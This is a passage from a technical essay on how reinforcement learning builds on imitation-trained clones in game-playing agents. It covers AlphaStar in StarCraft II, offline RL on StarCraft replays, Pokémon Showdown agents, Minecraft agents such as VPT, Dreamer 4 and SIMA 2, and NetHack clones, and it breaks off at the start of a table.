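Vinyals and colleagues tracked the units that their Protoss agents built and found that the main agents' mix shifted over the 44 days of training, while the exploiters moved quickly through very different armies. DeepMind's January announcement describes a similar progression in the earlier version. Agents in that league first favored risky early attacks, such as rushes with Photon Cannons, which are defensive buildings that a player can put up near the enemy's base. Later agents dropped these attacks for other plans, including building more workers than usual and sacrificing two flying units to disrupt the opponent's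 economy. DeepMind called some of the later strategies drastically new compared with those of earlier agents in the league, but human players may have used them before.

Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, examined this question for the January version. The agent's two most striking habits were building large numbers of workers and relying on Stalkers, a ranged Protoss unit that can teleport short distances. Irpan found that neither was entirely new, but AlphaStar took both further than people had. Human players also built many workers, but often stopped before their base reached its maximum income. AlphaStar's reliance on Stalkers may have depended on superhuman control, since viewers saw that version reach 900 or even 1,500 actions per minute in short bursts.

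AlphaStar still built extra workers after DeepMind tightened its action limits before the ladder test. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said the final agent built more workers than its base could support, to prepare for expanding later. This is probably the clearest example of a distinctive strategy in the final agent. His full statement appears in Vice's *DeepMind’s ‘Starcraft II’ AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players*. The figure in the headline should be 99.8%.

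Even so, a distinctive pattern over a whole game can come from modest changes to single decisions. Suppose the pattern requires 30 separate choices to build another worker, and the clone makes each one with 70% probability. It would complete the pattern about once in 44,000 games. If reinforcement learning raised each probability to 97%, the agent would complete it in 40% of games. An observer would see a new strategy, although at each step the agent was only doing more often what the clone already did most of the time. The KL penalty for such changes is relatively small.

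Professional players disagreed about how original the final agent was. In DeepMind's October announcement, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credited it with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". Wünsch, a co-author of the paper, emphasized its excellent and precise control, which he said did not feel superhuman. Both players had advised DeepMind or played test matches for it.

Two British professionals with no such role were less enthusiastic in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, who had studied the Zerg games, thought that AlphaStar often made inefficient strategic decisions but executed them very well and could do many things at once. He wanted to see it come up with more innovations of its own. Zerg was AlphaStar's weakest race, so his assessment may be too harsh for the other two agents. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha recalled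 a game in which AlphaStar did not adapt to an opponent who built only flying units, and lost.

Hayward's description suggests sharpening, in which the agent carries out familiar plans more reliably. Speed alone does not explain the improvement. In the smaller experiment, halving the number of actions the agent could take lowered its rating by only 4 Elo points, while doubling the number lowered it by 129. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions may spend their training on fine control instead of learning varied strategies. Wünsch similarly recalled in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that the play became more diverse soon after DeepMind tightened the limits.

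In an example from the same interview, AlphaStar used a single unit to block a gap in its defensive wall. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning, and especially to the exploiters, which would slip through any imperfect wall. Human players block gaps this way too, so the clone's training data probably contained many instances of the technique, but training against the exploiters rewarded using it every time.

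They helped less against strategies that were rare in the league. During training, the main agents beat a growing share of 17 test strategies that DeepMind had kept out of the league, but these were also modeled on human games. Sekha pointed out that strange armies are more typical of weaker players. AlphaStar's training opponents all descended from clones of fairly strong players, which may be why it was unprepared for an all-air army.

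DeepMind did not report how often the clone produced the final agent's characteristic behavior, such as the extra workers. Vinyals and colleagues released every game the agents played on the ladder, so anyone could make a first estimate by counting the workers at the five-minute mark in the clone's 90 games and the final agent's 90. If even a few of the clone's games reached the final agent's usual number, reinforcement learning had made an existing habit more frequent. If none did, many more games by the clone would be needed to show that the habit was new.

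## Reinforcement learning from recorded games alone: StarCraft II replays

In AlphaStar's reinforcement learning stage, the agents began both to learn from wins and losses and to play games of their own. DeepMind later separated these changes in AlphaStar Unplugged, a StarCraft II benchmark for offline RL. Mathieu and colleagues trained clones and offline RL agents on the same 1.4 million human games. The rules let researchers run new games to measure an agent's strength, but not to train it.

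An offline RL agent therefore gets no more practice than a clone does. If it beats the clone, the most likely reason is that it used the results of the recorded games.

The recordings cover more than 30 years of play by people rated above 3,500 MMR. A single network had to play all three races on ten maps. During training, it received the rating of the player whose actions it was predicting. The researchers set this input to its maximum in test games, so even the plain clone imitated the strongest players in the data instead of average ones.

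### One round of improvement

The recipe that worked began with a network that learned to predict both the players' actions and the result of the game. Its value function picked the eventual winner in 72% of situations. Mathieu and colleagues then trained the policy on the recordings again, this time with a method called offline actor-critic. In its simplest form, the update for a recorded action is

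Δθ ∝ ρ · [r + V(s′) − V(s)] · ∇ log π(a|s), with a taken from a recorded game.

V is the value function, s′ is the situation after the action, and r is the reward, which stays at zero until the game ends. The bracket measures how much the player's prospects improved. If V rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the action becomes more probable, even if the player went on to lose. The factor ρ is the policy's probability for the action divided by the clone's, with a cap of 1. It shrinks the update for actions that the policy has already moved away from. (DeepMind's full version looks 32 to 64 steps ahead and slightly discounts later results.)

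The value function stays fixed during this stage. It estimates how the game would end if human players continued it, so the policy gets only one round of improvement over human play.

Another successful agent, based on DeepMind's MuZero program, used the value function only while playing. It learned to predict the players' actions, how the game would develop and the result, but its training did not favor winning actions. During a game, it sampled about 20 actions from its predictions of what the players would do and searched ahead to compare them.

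In each action, both methods improved only the type of order and the delay before the next one. Imitation alone determined which units received the order and where they went, so the results may understate what offline RL could achieve.

### Why further rounds failed

Reinforcement learning normally updates the value function as the policy changes. When Mathieu and colleagues did this offline, the agent's win rate rose and then fell, while its policy moved further and further from the players'. The value function was then being applied to a style of play that the recordings did not contain.

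Errors in the value function do not cancel out, because the policy shifts toward actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose 20 actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.19 too high on average. An agent that plays new games will try that action, find that it is no better than the others, and lower the estimate. An offline agent cannot test the action, so it keeps the inflated estimate and uses it in the next round of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem extrapolation error. Remedies include keeping the policy close to the data and learning values only for actions that the data contain.

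The MuZero agent had the same problem. When Mathieu and colleagues trained it on the results of its own searches, its policy quickly collapsed to a few overrated actions. They also trained a new network to imitate one round of search, then ran search with that network. It played worse with the second round of search than without it.

Q-learning is especially vulnerable. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action in every situation and trains each estimate toward

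r + max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available next. Taking the maximum favors overestimates at every step. A StarCraft II game gives no reward until its end, after roughly a thousand decisions, so an error can pass through many estimates before a real result corrects it. The Q-learning agents won 0% of their games against very_hard, the strongest built-in opponent that plays by the game's rules. They failed even though they only had to learn which type of order to give, and standard repairs to the algorithm did not help.

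Four methods that also estimate action values but stay closer to the recorded actions won 83% to 84% of their games against very_hard. Staying close to the data prevented a collapse, but using the reward didn't improve on the plain clone, which won 84%.

### The 90% win rate and the ratings behind it

Mathieu and colleagues fixed the rating of very_hard at 1000 and rated the other agents relative to it.

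| Agent | Elo | Wins against very_hard |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1380 | 88% |
| MuZero agent without search | 1425 | 92% |
| Clone fine-tuned on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Offline actor-critic with reweighted updates | 1563 | 97% |
| MuZero agent with search | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar clone, one network for all races | 1171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar clone, one network per race | 1280 | 82% |
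| The same, fine-tuned on top players' wins | 1545 | 94% |
| AlphaStar Final | 2968 | 100% |

The three offline RL agents are 168 to 198 points above the plain clone, which corresponds to winning 72% to 76% of games against it. The fine-tuned clone is a better comparison because it trained on 11 billion observations in total, as the two actor-critic agents did, while the plain clone trained on 10 billion. The offline RL agents are only 63 to 93 points above the fine-tuned clone, which corresponds to winning 59% to 63% of games. Mathieu and colleagues did only one training run per setting, so some of this small difference may be due to luck.

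The fine-tuned clone's additional training games were all wins, so the gap of 63 to 93 points measures what a learned value function adds beyond selecting good games. The MuZero agent, at the top of that range, also searched during play, which slowed it down but added 153 points over the same trained network without search.

The paper's abstract reports a 90% win rate against the "previously published AlphaStar behavior cloning agent". Mathieu and colleagues chose the all-race version of that agent, rated 1171, because their own agents also had to play every race, but it was a weak clone. Their new plain clone is rated 209 points higher, which gives it an expected win rate of 77% against the same opponent. The expected win rate for their fine-tuned clone is 86%, so better imitation explains most of the 90% win rate.

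One improvement was to remove the LSTM from AlphaStar's network, a type of memory that carries information from one step to the next. In the new experiments, clones with an LSTM won 70% of their games against very_hard, while clones with no memory won 84%.

Offline RL has almost no advantage over AlphaStar's best clone, which uses a separate fine-tuned network for each race. Based on that clone's rating of 1545, the offline RL agents would be expected to win only 50% to 55% of their games against it. This comparison slightly favors the clone, because specializing in one race helps. Specializing raised the rating of AlphaStar's clone from 1171 to 1280 before any fine-tuning.

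AlphaStar Final is 1,423 points above that best clone, a gap at least 15 times as large as the 63 to 93 points that offline RL gained over its own clone. Under the Elo formula, the clone would win about one game in 3,600, which is between the two estimates from the ladder ratings. The exact number is unreliable because AlphaStar Final's rating of 2968 depends on very rare events. It implies about one loss in 3,000 games against the best offline agent.

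The 1,423 points also don't measure the value of new play alone, because AlphaStar Final had one network per race and, by Mathieu and colleagues' account, several orders of magnitude more computing power. Judging by the reported training speeds, a main agent in the league processed about 200 times as many steps as the offline actor-critic did in its reinforcement learning stage.

DeepMind's smaller AlphaStar experiment narrows that difference. It used about ten times as many steps as the offline stage. Reinforcement learning with new games, the KL penalty and human strategies gained 604 points over the clone. The comparison is rough because the two scales rate agents against different opponents, but it suggests that playing new games added a good deal, apart from the full league's extra computing power.

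### Lower temperature and better games

Two simpler changes also made the clone stronger without a value function. The first was to lower its sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the agent favors its most probable actions. At a temperature of 1, the agent samples from the probabilities it learned. At 0.8, it raises each probability to the power of 1.25 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two available actions, one that had a 1% chance would then have about a 0.3% chance.

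This raised the clone's win rate against very_hard from 84% to 88%, a gain of about 58 Elo points. The match between AlphaGo's two policy networks lacks this kind of control.

However, temperature does not explain offline RL's lead in the ratings. The win rates published with the ratings match those at a temperature of 0.8, so the clones seem to have played at that temperature too. Lowering the temperature also raised the offline actor-critic agent's win rate from 93% to 98%. If offline RL had only made the clone more decisive, lowering the temperature should have helped less. Offline RL probably also changed which actions the policy preferred.

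The other change was to select better games, which worked only as a second stage:

| Recordings used for cloning | Number of recordings | Wins against very_hard |
|---|---|---|
| All players above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Only players above 6,000 MMR | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only wins by players above 6,000 MMR | 32,447 | 51% |
| All players, then wins above 6,200 MMR | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

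Each game provides two recordings, one for each player. The best games alone give a clone too few examples to learn from, but a clone that has already learned the basics from everyone's games can improve by fine-tuning on a small set of expert wins. In the final ratings, this fine-tuning added 105 points, more than any of the offline RL agents then gained over the fine-tuned clone.

Selecting by rating as well as result also avoids a weakness of the reward, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss regardless of the players' skill. The ladder matches players of similar skill, so a win mostly shows that a player did better than a similarly rated opponent. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a professional game.

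### Adding the agents' own games: competitive Pokémon

Later work on Pokémon repeated the comparison and then added games that the agents had played against each other. In competitive Pokémon, two players each bring a team of up to six creatures. On every turn, they choose an attack or swap in another creature, without knowing the opponent's full team. For *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 475,000 human battles from the website Pokémon Showdown, covering the first four generations of the game, each with its own rules.

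One of their offline RL methods imitated a recorded action only if a value function rated it above the policy's average, and another gave higher-rated actions more weight. A third also pushed the policy directly toward actions with high estimated values, including ones the player had not chosen. This third method did about as well as the others in Pokémon, although it is risky offline. Pokémon has at most nine actions per turn, while StarCraft II has about 10²⁶, so human records cover the options far better in Pokémon.

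Offline RL beat cloning at all three network sizes that Grigsby and colleagues tried. On the public ladder, a clone with 15 million parameters won 37% of its 378 battles, while an offline RL agent with 200 million won 50% of 446. The networks differ in size, and the ladder gives weaker players weaker opponents, so these win rates allow only a rough comparison of the two methods.

A flaw in the data explained part of offline RL's advantage. Saved battles omit a player's choice when it had no effect, for instance because the creature was asleep. Grigsby and colleagues had filled these gaps with guesses from an early, weak clone. The new clones copied the guesses as if people had made them, whereas offline RL could learn to discount them. Better guesses made no difference to offline RL but improved the 15-million-parameter clone enough to outperform the original 200-million-parameter clone.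 It still ranked below the offline RL agents in the paper's tests.

Later results put the two closer together. The research group's online documentation, UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, gives each agent's estimated chance of beating a random opponent from a pool of the project's own agents:

| Agent | Training data | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected clone (15 million parameters) | Human games | 24% | 36% | 39% | 35% |
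| Offline RL (200 million) | Human games | 25% | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| SyntheticRL-V0 (200 million) | Human games, plus agents' games in generations 1 and 3 | 41% | 38% | 48% | 40% |
| SyntheticRL-V2 (200 million) | Human games, plus agents' games in all four | 50% | 59% | 55% | 55% |

The corrected clone performs about as well as an offline RL agent 13 times its size, and a corrected clone as large as that agent might do better. On this evidence, learning from reward added little to careful imitation of the same human games, although most agents in the pool are stronger than these two, which may hide a difference between them.

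Adding the agents' own games made a clearer difference. SyntheticRL-V0 had such games for only two of the four generations. Its results rose by 16 and 9 points in those two, and by 3 points and 1 point in the others. The larger dataset and the change of training method applied to the whole network, so they can't easily explain why the gains were larger in the generations with the new games.

Grigsby and colleagues also checked whether extra training could account for such gains. They continued training the next version, SyntheticRL-V1, on 2 million recordings of games between its own recent versions. The resulting model beat the original V1 in 59% to 64% of games, depending on the generation. When they instead gave V1 the same amount of extra training on the old data, it beat the original in 48% to 54%.

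However, those self-play games did not consistently improve the agent's results against people. The agent had learned to expect opponents that played like V1. Grigsby and colleagues had more success with games between many different agents using deliberately unusual teams. On the human ladder, the 200-million-parameter agent trained only on human games had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the generation. SyntheticRL-V2 had a 64% to 80% chance, which placed it in the top 10% of active players. V2 also had an improved value function and some newer human games, so the agents' own games may not account for all of the improvement.

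Its successors continued in the same direction. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) released 18 million recordings of games between agents and 4 million from humans. In their 2025 competition, teams that built on the project's public RL agents took 13 of the 16 qualifying places. UT-Austin-RPL attributes almost all of the project's improvement to large and varied collections of games between agents.

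Training on more of these games helped more against other agents than against people. In the first generation, Kakuna, a December 2025 agent trained on the larger collection, scored 75% against the project's own pool of agents, compared with 50% for SyntheticRL-V2. Against humans, the score rose only from 77% to 82%. In the third and fourth generations, Kakuna did better than V2 against other agents but scored one or two points lower against people. The human ratings come from different periods, so small differences mean little, but results among related agents clearly overstated the progress against human players.

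## Reaching rewards too rare for an untrained agent: diamond tools in Minecraft

The clones in Go, StarCraft II and Pokémon could play whole games and win some of them, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on from the start. In Minecraft, a goal can be so remote that an agent never reaches it by chance. In 2022, OpenAI chose such a goal, which was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. None of its clones got further than stone tools. After reinforcement learning, its agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games.

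Skilled Minecraft players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second, to make a diamond pickaxe. They first hit trees to collect logs, cut the logs into planks, and turn the planks into sticks and a crafting table. At the table, they make a wooden pickaxe, which they use to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. They then mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, smelt it into ingots in the furnace, and make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. The diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks.

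### Learning to act from online video

People have posted an enormous amount of Minecraft play online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed, and training an agent to imitate them requires that information. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) solved this problem in two steps.

First, they paid contractors to play while a program recorded the screen, every key press and every mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each frame from the video before and after it. This is easier than cloning because the later frames show the action's effect. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the inventory key, whereas a clone has to predict the key press before the inventory appears. The inverse dynamics model was 90.6% accurate on key presses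 in recordings it had not trained on.

The team then gathered about 270,000 hours of online video. They removed footage of other game modes and footage with logos or faces overlaid, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled each frame with an action, and a clone with 0.5 billion parameters learned to predict those actions from the current and earlier frames alone.

Players press nothing in 35% of frames, but early agents trained to imitate them were often idle more than 95% of the time. Removing the idle frames from the training data fixed the problem and increased crafting.

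### Why reinforcement learning needed a clone

Even a log, the first item on the route, is nearly impossible to get by accident. An agent facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive frames to get one. If it attacks at random in half of all frames, its chance of holding the button that long is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. OpenAI's reinforcement learning run lasted 16.8 billion frames. A random agent that spent all of them in front of a tree would still have had less than a one in 60 million chance of getting a single log.

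When Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from random weights, the agent earned almost nothing. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but never learned to collect logs reliably. (DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), did find diamonds without demonstrations, but it had simplified crafting commands.)

The base clone could already chop down trees, make planks and build crafting tables. A table takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. The clone made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44, but it gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce.

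The team then fine-tuned the clone separately on two narrower sets of recordings, still without any reward. After training on about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house, the clone made wooden and stone tools, which the base clone had not done. The other set contained about 3,000 hours from the first five minutes of online videos in which players started a new world. The clone trained on this set made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the base clone and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new behavior. These early-game videos were already part of the original 70,000 hours, so fine-tuning on them mostly made existing behavior more frequent.

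### A reward for every item on the route

Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an early-game clone with about 248 million parameters, half the size of the main one, to save computing power. The agent played roughly 1.4 million ten-minute games over six days. It earned rewards for items up to the number that a player might need:

| Items, with the number rewarded | Reward for the full number of each |
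|---|---|
| Logs (8), planks (20), sticks (16), crafting table (1), wooden pickaxe (1), cobblestone (11), stone pickaxe (1), furnace (1) | 1 |
| Coal (5), torches (16) | 2 |
| Iron ore (3), iron ingots (3), iron pickaxe (1) | 4 |
| Diamonds (3), diamond pickaxe (1) | 8, and the same rate for any more |

Each log was therefore worth 1/8 of a point and each diamond 8/3. Everything up to and including the iron pickaxe added up to 24 points.

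The finished agent averaged about 25 points. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Contractors with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The agent outperformed people up to the first diamond, but after finding one it made the pickaxe only about one time in eight, compared with about four times in five for people. The agent had the least practice at this last stage because so few of its games got that far.

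The comparison runs show how much the starting point mattered:

| Agent | Furthest it got |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | Occasional sticks |
| Base clone | Crafting table |
| Early-game clone | Crafting table, more often |
| House-building clone | Stone tools |
| Reinforcement learning from the early-game clone, no KL penalty | Crafting table |
| Reinforcement learning from the base clone | Iron ore and furnace |
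| Reinforcement learning from the early-game clone | Diamond pickaxe |

The run from the base clone earned about 13 points. It collected iron ore and built furnaces but never learned to smelt the ore, even though ingots earned a reward. Baker and colleagues think the clone was too unlikely to smelt anything even when it had the materials, so the reward would have had no smelting to reinforce.

A more advanced clone was not a better starting point in a preliminary experiment with slightly different settings. Reinforcement learning from the house-building clone was ahead at first, as expected, since that clone already made stone tools. After about 800,000 games, the run from the early-game clone overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron, possibly because the contractors who built the houses had instructions to use only dirt, wood and sand as materials and only wooden or stone tools. Imitating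 them may have made smelting even less likely than before.

### Protecting skills before they earn anything

Without the KL penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games. The agent collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items the early-game clone could already obtain. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. While training improves log collecting, it also changes weights that later skills depend on, and the agent earns no reward that would preserve those skills until it gets far enough to use them.

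The form of their penalty suits this problem. It reverses the roles of the two policies in the formula given earlier:

Σ π_clone(a|s) · log [π_clone(a|s) / π(a|s)].

Suppose the clone takes a certain action 1% of the time and training cuts this to 0.01%. The reversed penalty is 0.036, nearly four times the 0.009 under the earlier form. As the probability falls toward zero, the reversed penalty grows without limit, while the earlier form levels off at about 0.01. So the agent can't abandon something the clone does only occasionally, such as using a furnace, without incurring a large penalty. The team also weakened the penalty a little after each round of training, down to about 14% of its initial strength. This left the agent freer to depart from human play once it had learned the later steps.

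The comparison is imperfect. The run without the penalty used a learning rate about one-seventh as high, the best of five the team tried, because at the normal rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. Each result also comes from a single training run. But the difference between a crafting table and a diamond pickaxe is too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs, and in the AlphaStar experiment, reinforcement learning also improved the agent much more with a penalty than without one.

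### Were the later steps new?

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) later tested OpenAI's early-game clone in 1,000 hour-long games. The clone never made a furnace or a wooden, stone or iron pickaxe, and never found a diamond. It picked up cobblestone in 6.9% of games and iron in 0.1%, but through lucky events such as explosions and treasure chests.

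The clone may have had the skills despite these zeros. Zero successes in 1,000 games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and the reinforcement learning run included 1,400 times as many games, though shorter ones, so it could have produced successes too rare to appear in 1,000. OpenAI's smallest clone, with 71 million parameters, made a few wooden tools without fine-tuning, so the larger clones could probably make them occasionally too.

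Whether reinforcement learning can reach a step depends on how likely the clone is to take it after completing the earlier ones, because training can make those earlier steps more reliable. Suppose the clone builds a crafting table in 5% of games and, when it has a table, makes a wooden pickaxe 1% of the time. It then makes a pickaxe in one game out of 2,000. Once reinforcement learning has made the table nearly certain, the agent makes a pickaxe in about one game out of 100, even though it is no better at making pickaxes.

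The item rewards make this work along the whole route. If there were ten steps and each had a 10% chance once the previous one was complete, an agent rewarded only at the end would succeed in one game out of ten billion. With a reward at each step, it can master the steps in order, needing only about ten games to reach the next reward for the first time. Baker and colleagues chose the rewards by working backward from the diamond pickaxe through everything needed to make it, so the agent did not have to discover that iron leads to diamonds. None of their reported runs rewarded the diamond pickaxe alone.

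However, the rewards left much for the agent to work out. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and nothing in between earns a reward. Some rewards also encouraged actions that made the next step harder. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent then has no table for making the stone pickaxe. By the end of training, the agent had learned to return to tables it had placed earlier, to search caves and mine in efficient patterns, and to burn its old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel.

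The training videos may have shown people doing all of this. They included players smelting with furnaces, and the team's search terms covered survival guides and long series of recorded games, which almost certainly showed diamond mining too. The early-game videos used for fine-tuning stopped after five minutes, so they could have taught the agent little about diamonds directly.

The clone did not complete even the early stages of making a diamond pickaxe, so the whole task was a new skill in the sense that the clone would not have managed it in any practical number of attempts. It is harder to tell whether the individual steps were new. Baker and colleagues could have tested one by placing the clone next to a furnace with iron ore and fuel and counting how often it smelted an ingot. A rate of one in a thousand would suggest that reinforcement learning combined steps the clone could already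 do, though rarely.

### Diamonds without playing the game

Dreamer 4, an agent developed by Hafner and colleagues, obtained diamonds after training on 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings, without playing the real game during training. This approach separates imitation from reinforcement learning more cleanly.

Training began with a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from the previous ones and the player's actions. The network was then trained further to predict success at 20 tasks, such as crafting an iron pickaxe, and to imitate the players, which produced a clone. The last stage was reinforcement learning inside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chose actions, the world model generated what would follow, and the network's own reward predictions scored the result. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the clone.

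Dreamer 4 uses offline RL, but unlike the StarCraft II agents in the previous section, it can try actions missing from the recordings by simulating them. The results are useful as long as the simulation is accurate. The world model's context covers only 9.6 seconds of play, and the model sometimes changes the items in the inventory, so a value function has to estimate the longer-term consequences.

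In the tests, Dreamer 4 and most of the clones received a fixed series of prompts, starting with collecting ten logs and ending with mining diamonds. Each agent played 1,000 hour-long games. One of the clones started from Gemma 3, a general model from Google for images and text:

| Item | VPT early-game clone, no prompts | Clone trained from scratch | Gemma 3 clone | World-model clone, no prompts | World-model clone | Dreamer 4 |
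|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | none | 0.7% |

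The last two columns show the same agent before and after reinforcement learning. Its success rate barely changed for items up to the stone pickaxe, but rose by a factor of 1.4 for iron ingots and 1.7 for iron pickaxes. The agent also became faster, making iron pickaxes after an average of 13 minutes instead of 17.

The prompts raised the share of games in which the world-model clone made an iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%, an even larger difference than reinforcement learning made. Much of an imitator's difficulty is therefore in pursuing the right item at the right time. OpenAI's agent had to learn the order of items from its rewards, while Dreamer 4 received it in its input.

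Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven games and its clone in none. The clone had trained on recordings of diamond mining, one of the 20 tasks. Dreamer 4 had an iron pickaxe more often, which must explain part of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it. If the clone had been as good as Dreamer 4 at finding diamonds once it had an iron pickaxe, it should have found about four diamonds in its 169 games with one. These numbers are small, so the clone might still have found a diamond if it had played a few thousand games.

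Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate is far below the almost 20% that OpenAI's agent achieved in games one-sixth as long. But OpenAI's agent had much more experience, with about 70,000 hours of online video and roughly 200,000 hours of new play. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than OpenAI's clones, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI had before filtering. The videos OpenAI actually trained on amount to about 28 times Dreamer 4's data.

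Both agents used a mouse and keyboard, but Dreamer 4 saw images of 640 by 360 pixels and OpenAI's agent only 128 by 128. The test may also have been unfavorable to OpenAI's clones. The base clone made a crafting table in 1.7% of the hour-long games, while OpenAI had measured an average of 0.19 tables per hour. Games with several tables could explain part of this 11-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

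### Later agents with many tasks

Results from a single chain of items are weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning improves general ability. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) took a Minecraft agent trained by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 automatically generated tasks. In each task, the agent saw a picture of an object from a viewpoint other than its own and had to find the object and approach, break, use or hunt it.

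Reinforcement learning raised average success from 7% to 28%. Success at hunting with a bow rose from less than 1% to 28%. Cai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reinforcement learning brought out rare abilities the clone already had. That is plausible, since even a 0.5% success rate would provide 50 successes in 10,000 attempts. The improvement also carried over to other 3D games and to a small wheeled robot, so the agent had not just memorized its training tasks.

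As in OpenAI's experiments, training without a KL penalty became unstable and eventually collapsed, and training without a clone failed. Cai and colleagues also found that an agent learned faster from a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks than from hard tasks alone, even though only a third of the mixture was hard. The easy tasks seem to have provided early successes, as OpenAI's rewards for logs and planks did.

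Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of actions that it depends on for exploration. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Minecraft agent that could choose between high-level commands and individual key presses. After a first round of reinforcement learning on single decisions, the agent relied so heavily on certain kinds of action that it explored too little to do well at long tasks. The team relabeled the human recordings with the agent's preferred kinds of action where these were correct, trained a new agent to imitate the relabeled recordings, and then applied reinforcement learning to whole tasks.

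Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 follows instructions in many 3D games. The SIMA Team (2025) built it from a Gemini language model, trained it mainly on human play and then applied reinforcement learning. The main game results compare the finished agent with its predecessor and with people, so they don't show how much each training stage contributed. Training on human play was essential, since Gemini models without it completed only 3% to 7% of the automatically scored tasks.

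A further experiment tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on. The agent attempted a fixed set of tasks, a Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on these scored attempts. At first it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, with no human demonstrations of the game.

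The same kind of model scored the agent during training and in the final evaluation, so the agent may partly have learned to produce videos that score well. A second test, in ASKA, is more convincing. Gemini also chose the practice tasks there, and people then gave the trained agent instructions as it played. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The SIMA Team describes some of the improvements as new skills, such as putting out a campfire, but a failing score before training does not prove that the original agent could never do it.

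## Improving a clone without losing what it learned: NetHack

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning failed in Minecraft without a KL penalty, and attributed the failure to forgetting. Researchers working on NetHack tested this explanation more directly. They saved games at points deep in the dungeon and checked throughout training how well the agent could still play from there.

A NetHack player wins by descending through the dungeon, retrieving an amulet and climbing back out. The game normally assigns a random character, such as a monk, a healer or a tourist, and some are much harder to play than others. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million human games from a public server. About 22,000 of them, or 1.5%, ended in a win. Researchers usually reward their agents for each increase in the game's running score.

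### A hand-written program as the teacher

The human recordings show the screen but not which keys the players pressed, so most NetHack clones learn from a program called AutoAscend instead. AutoAscend won the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition for both hand-written and neural agents, with nearly five times the mean score of the best neural entry. It has no neural network; its programmers wrote eleven strategies for goals such as fighting monsters, finding safe food and exploring, and a controller that uses fixed rules to pick one at each step (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023, *NetHack is Hard to Hack*). It can even solve Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon where the player pushes boulders into pits.

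AutoAscend is a competent player but not an expert. Its mean score with random characters is 10,105, compared with 127,218 for the human games. But a few very long games raise the human mean, and the median human score is only 836.

A limited supply of games and averaging over people of different strength are likely causes of weakness in the Go and StarCraft clones. The NetHack clones had neither problem, because they learned from a single program that researchers could run for as many games as they wanted. The clones still fell far short of that program.

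Hambro and colleagues trained agents on about 110,000 AutoAscend games, with 3 billion steps in total. They tested some agents with random characters and others only as a Human Monk, one of the easier characters. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, later gave AutoAscend's own average as a Human Monk, which completes the comparison:

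| Agent | Random characters | Human Monk |
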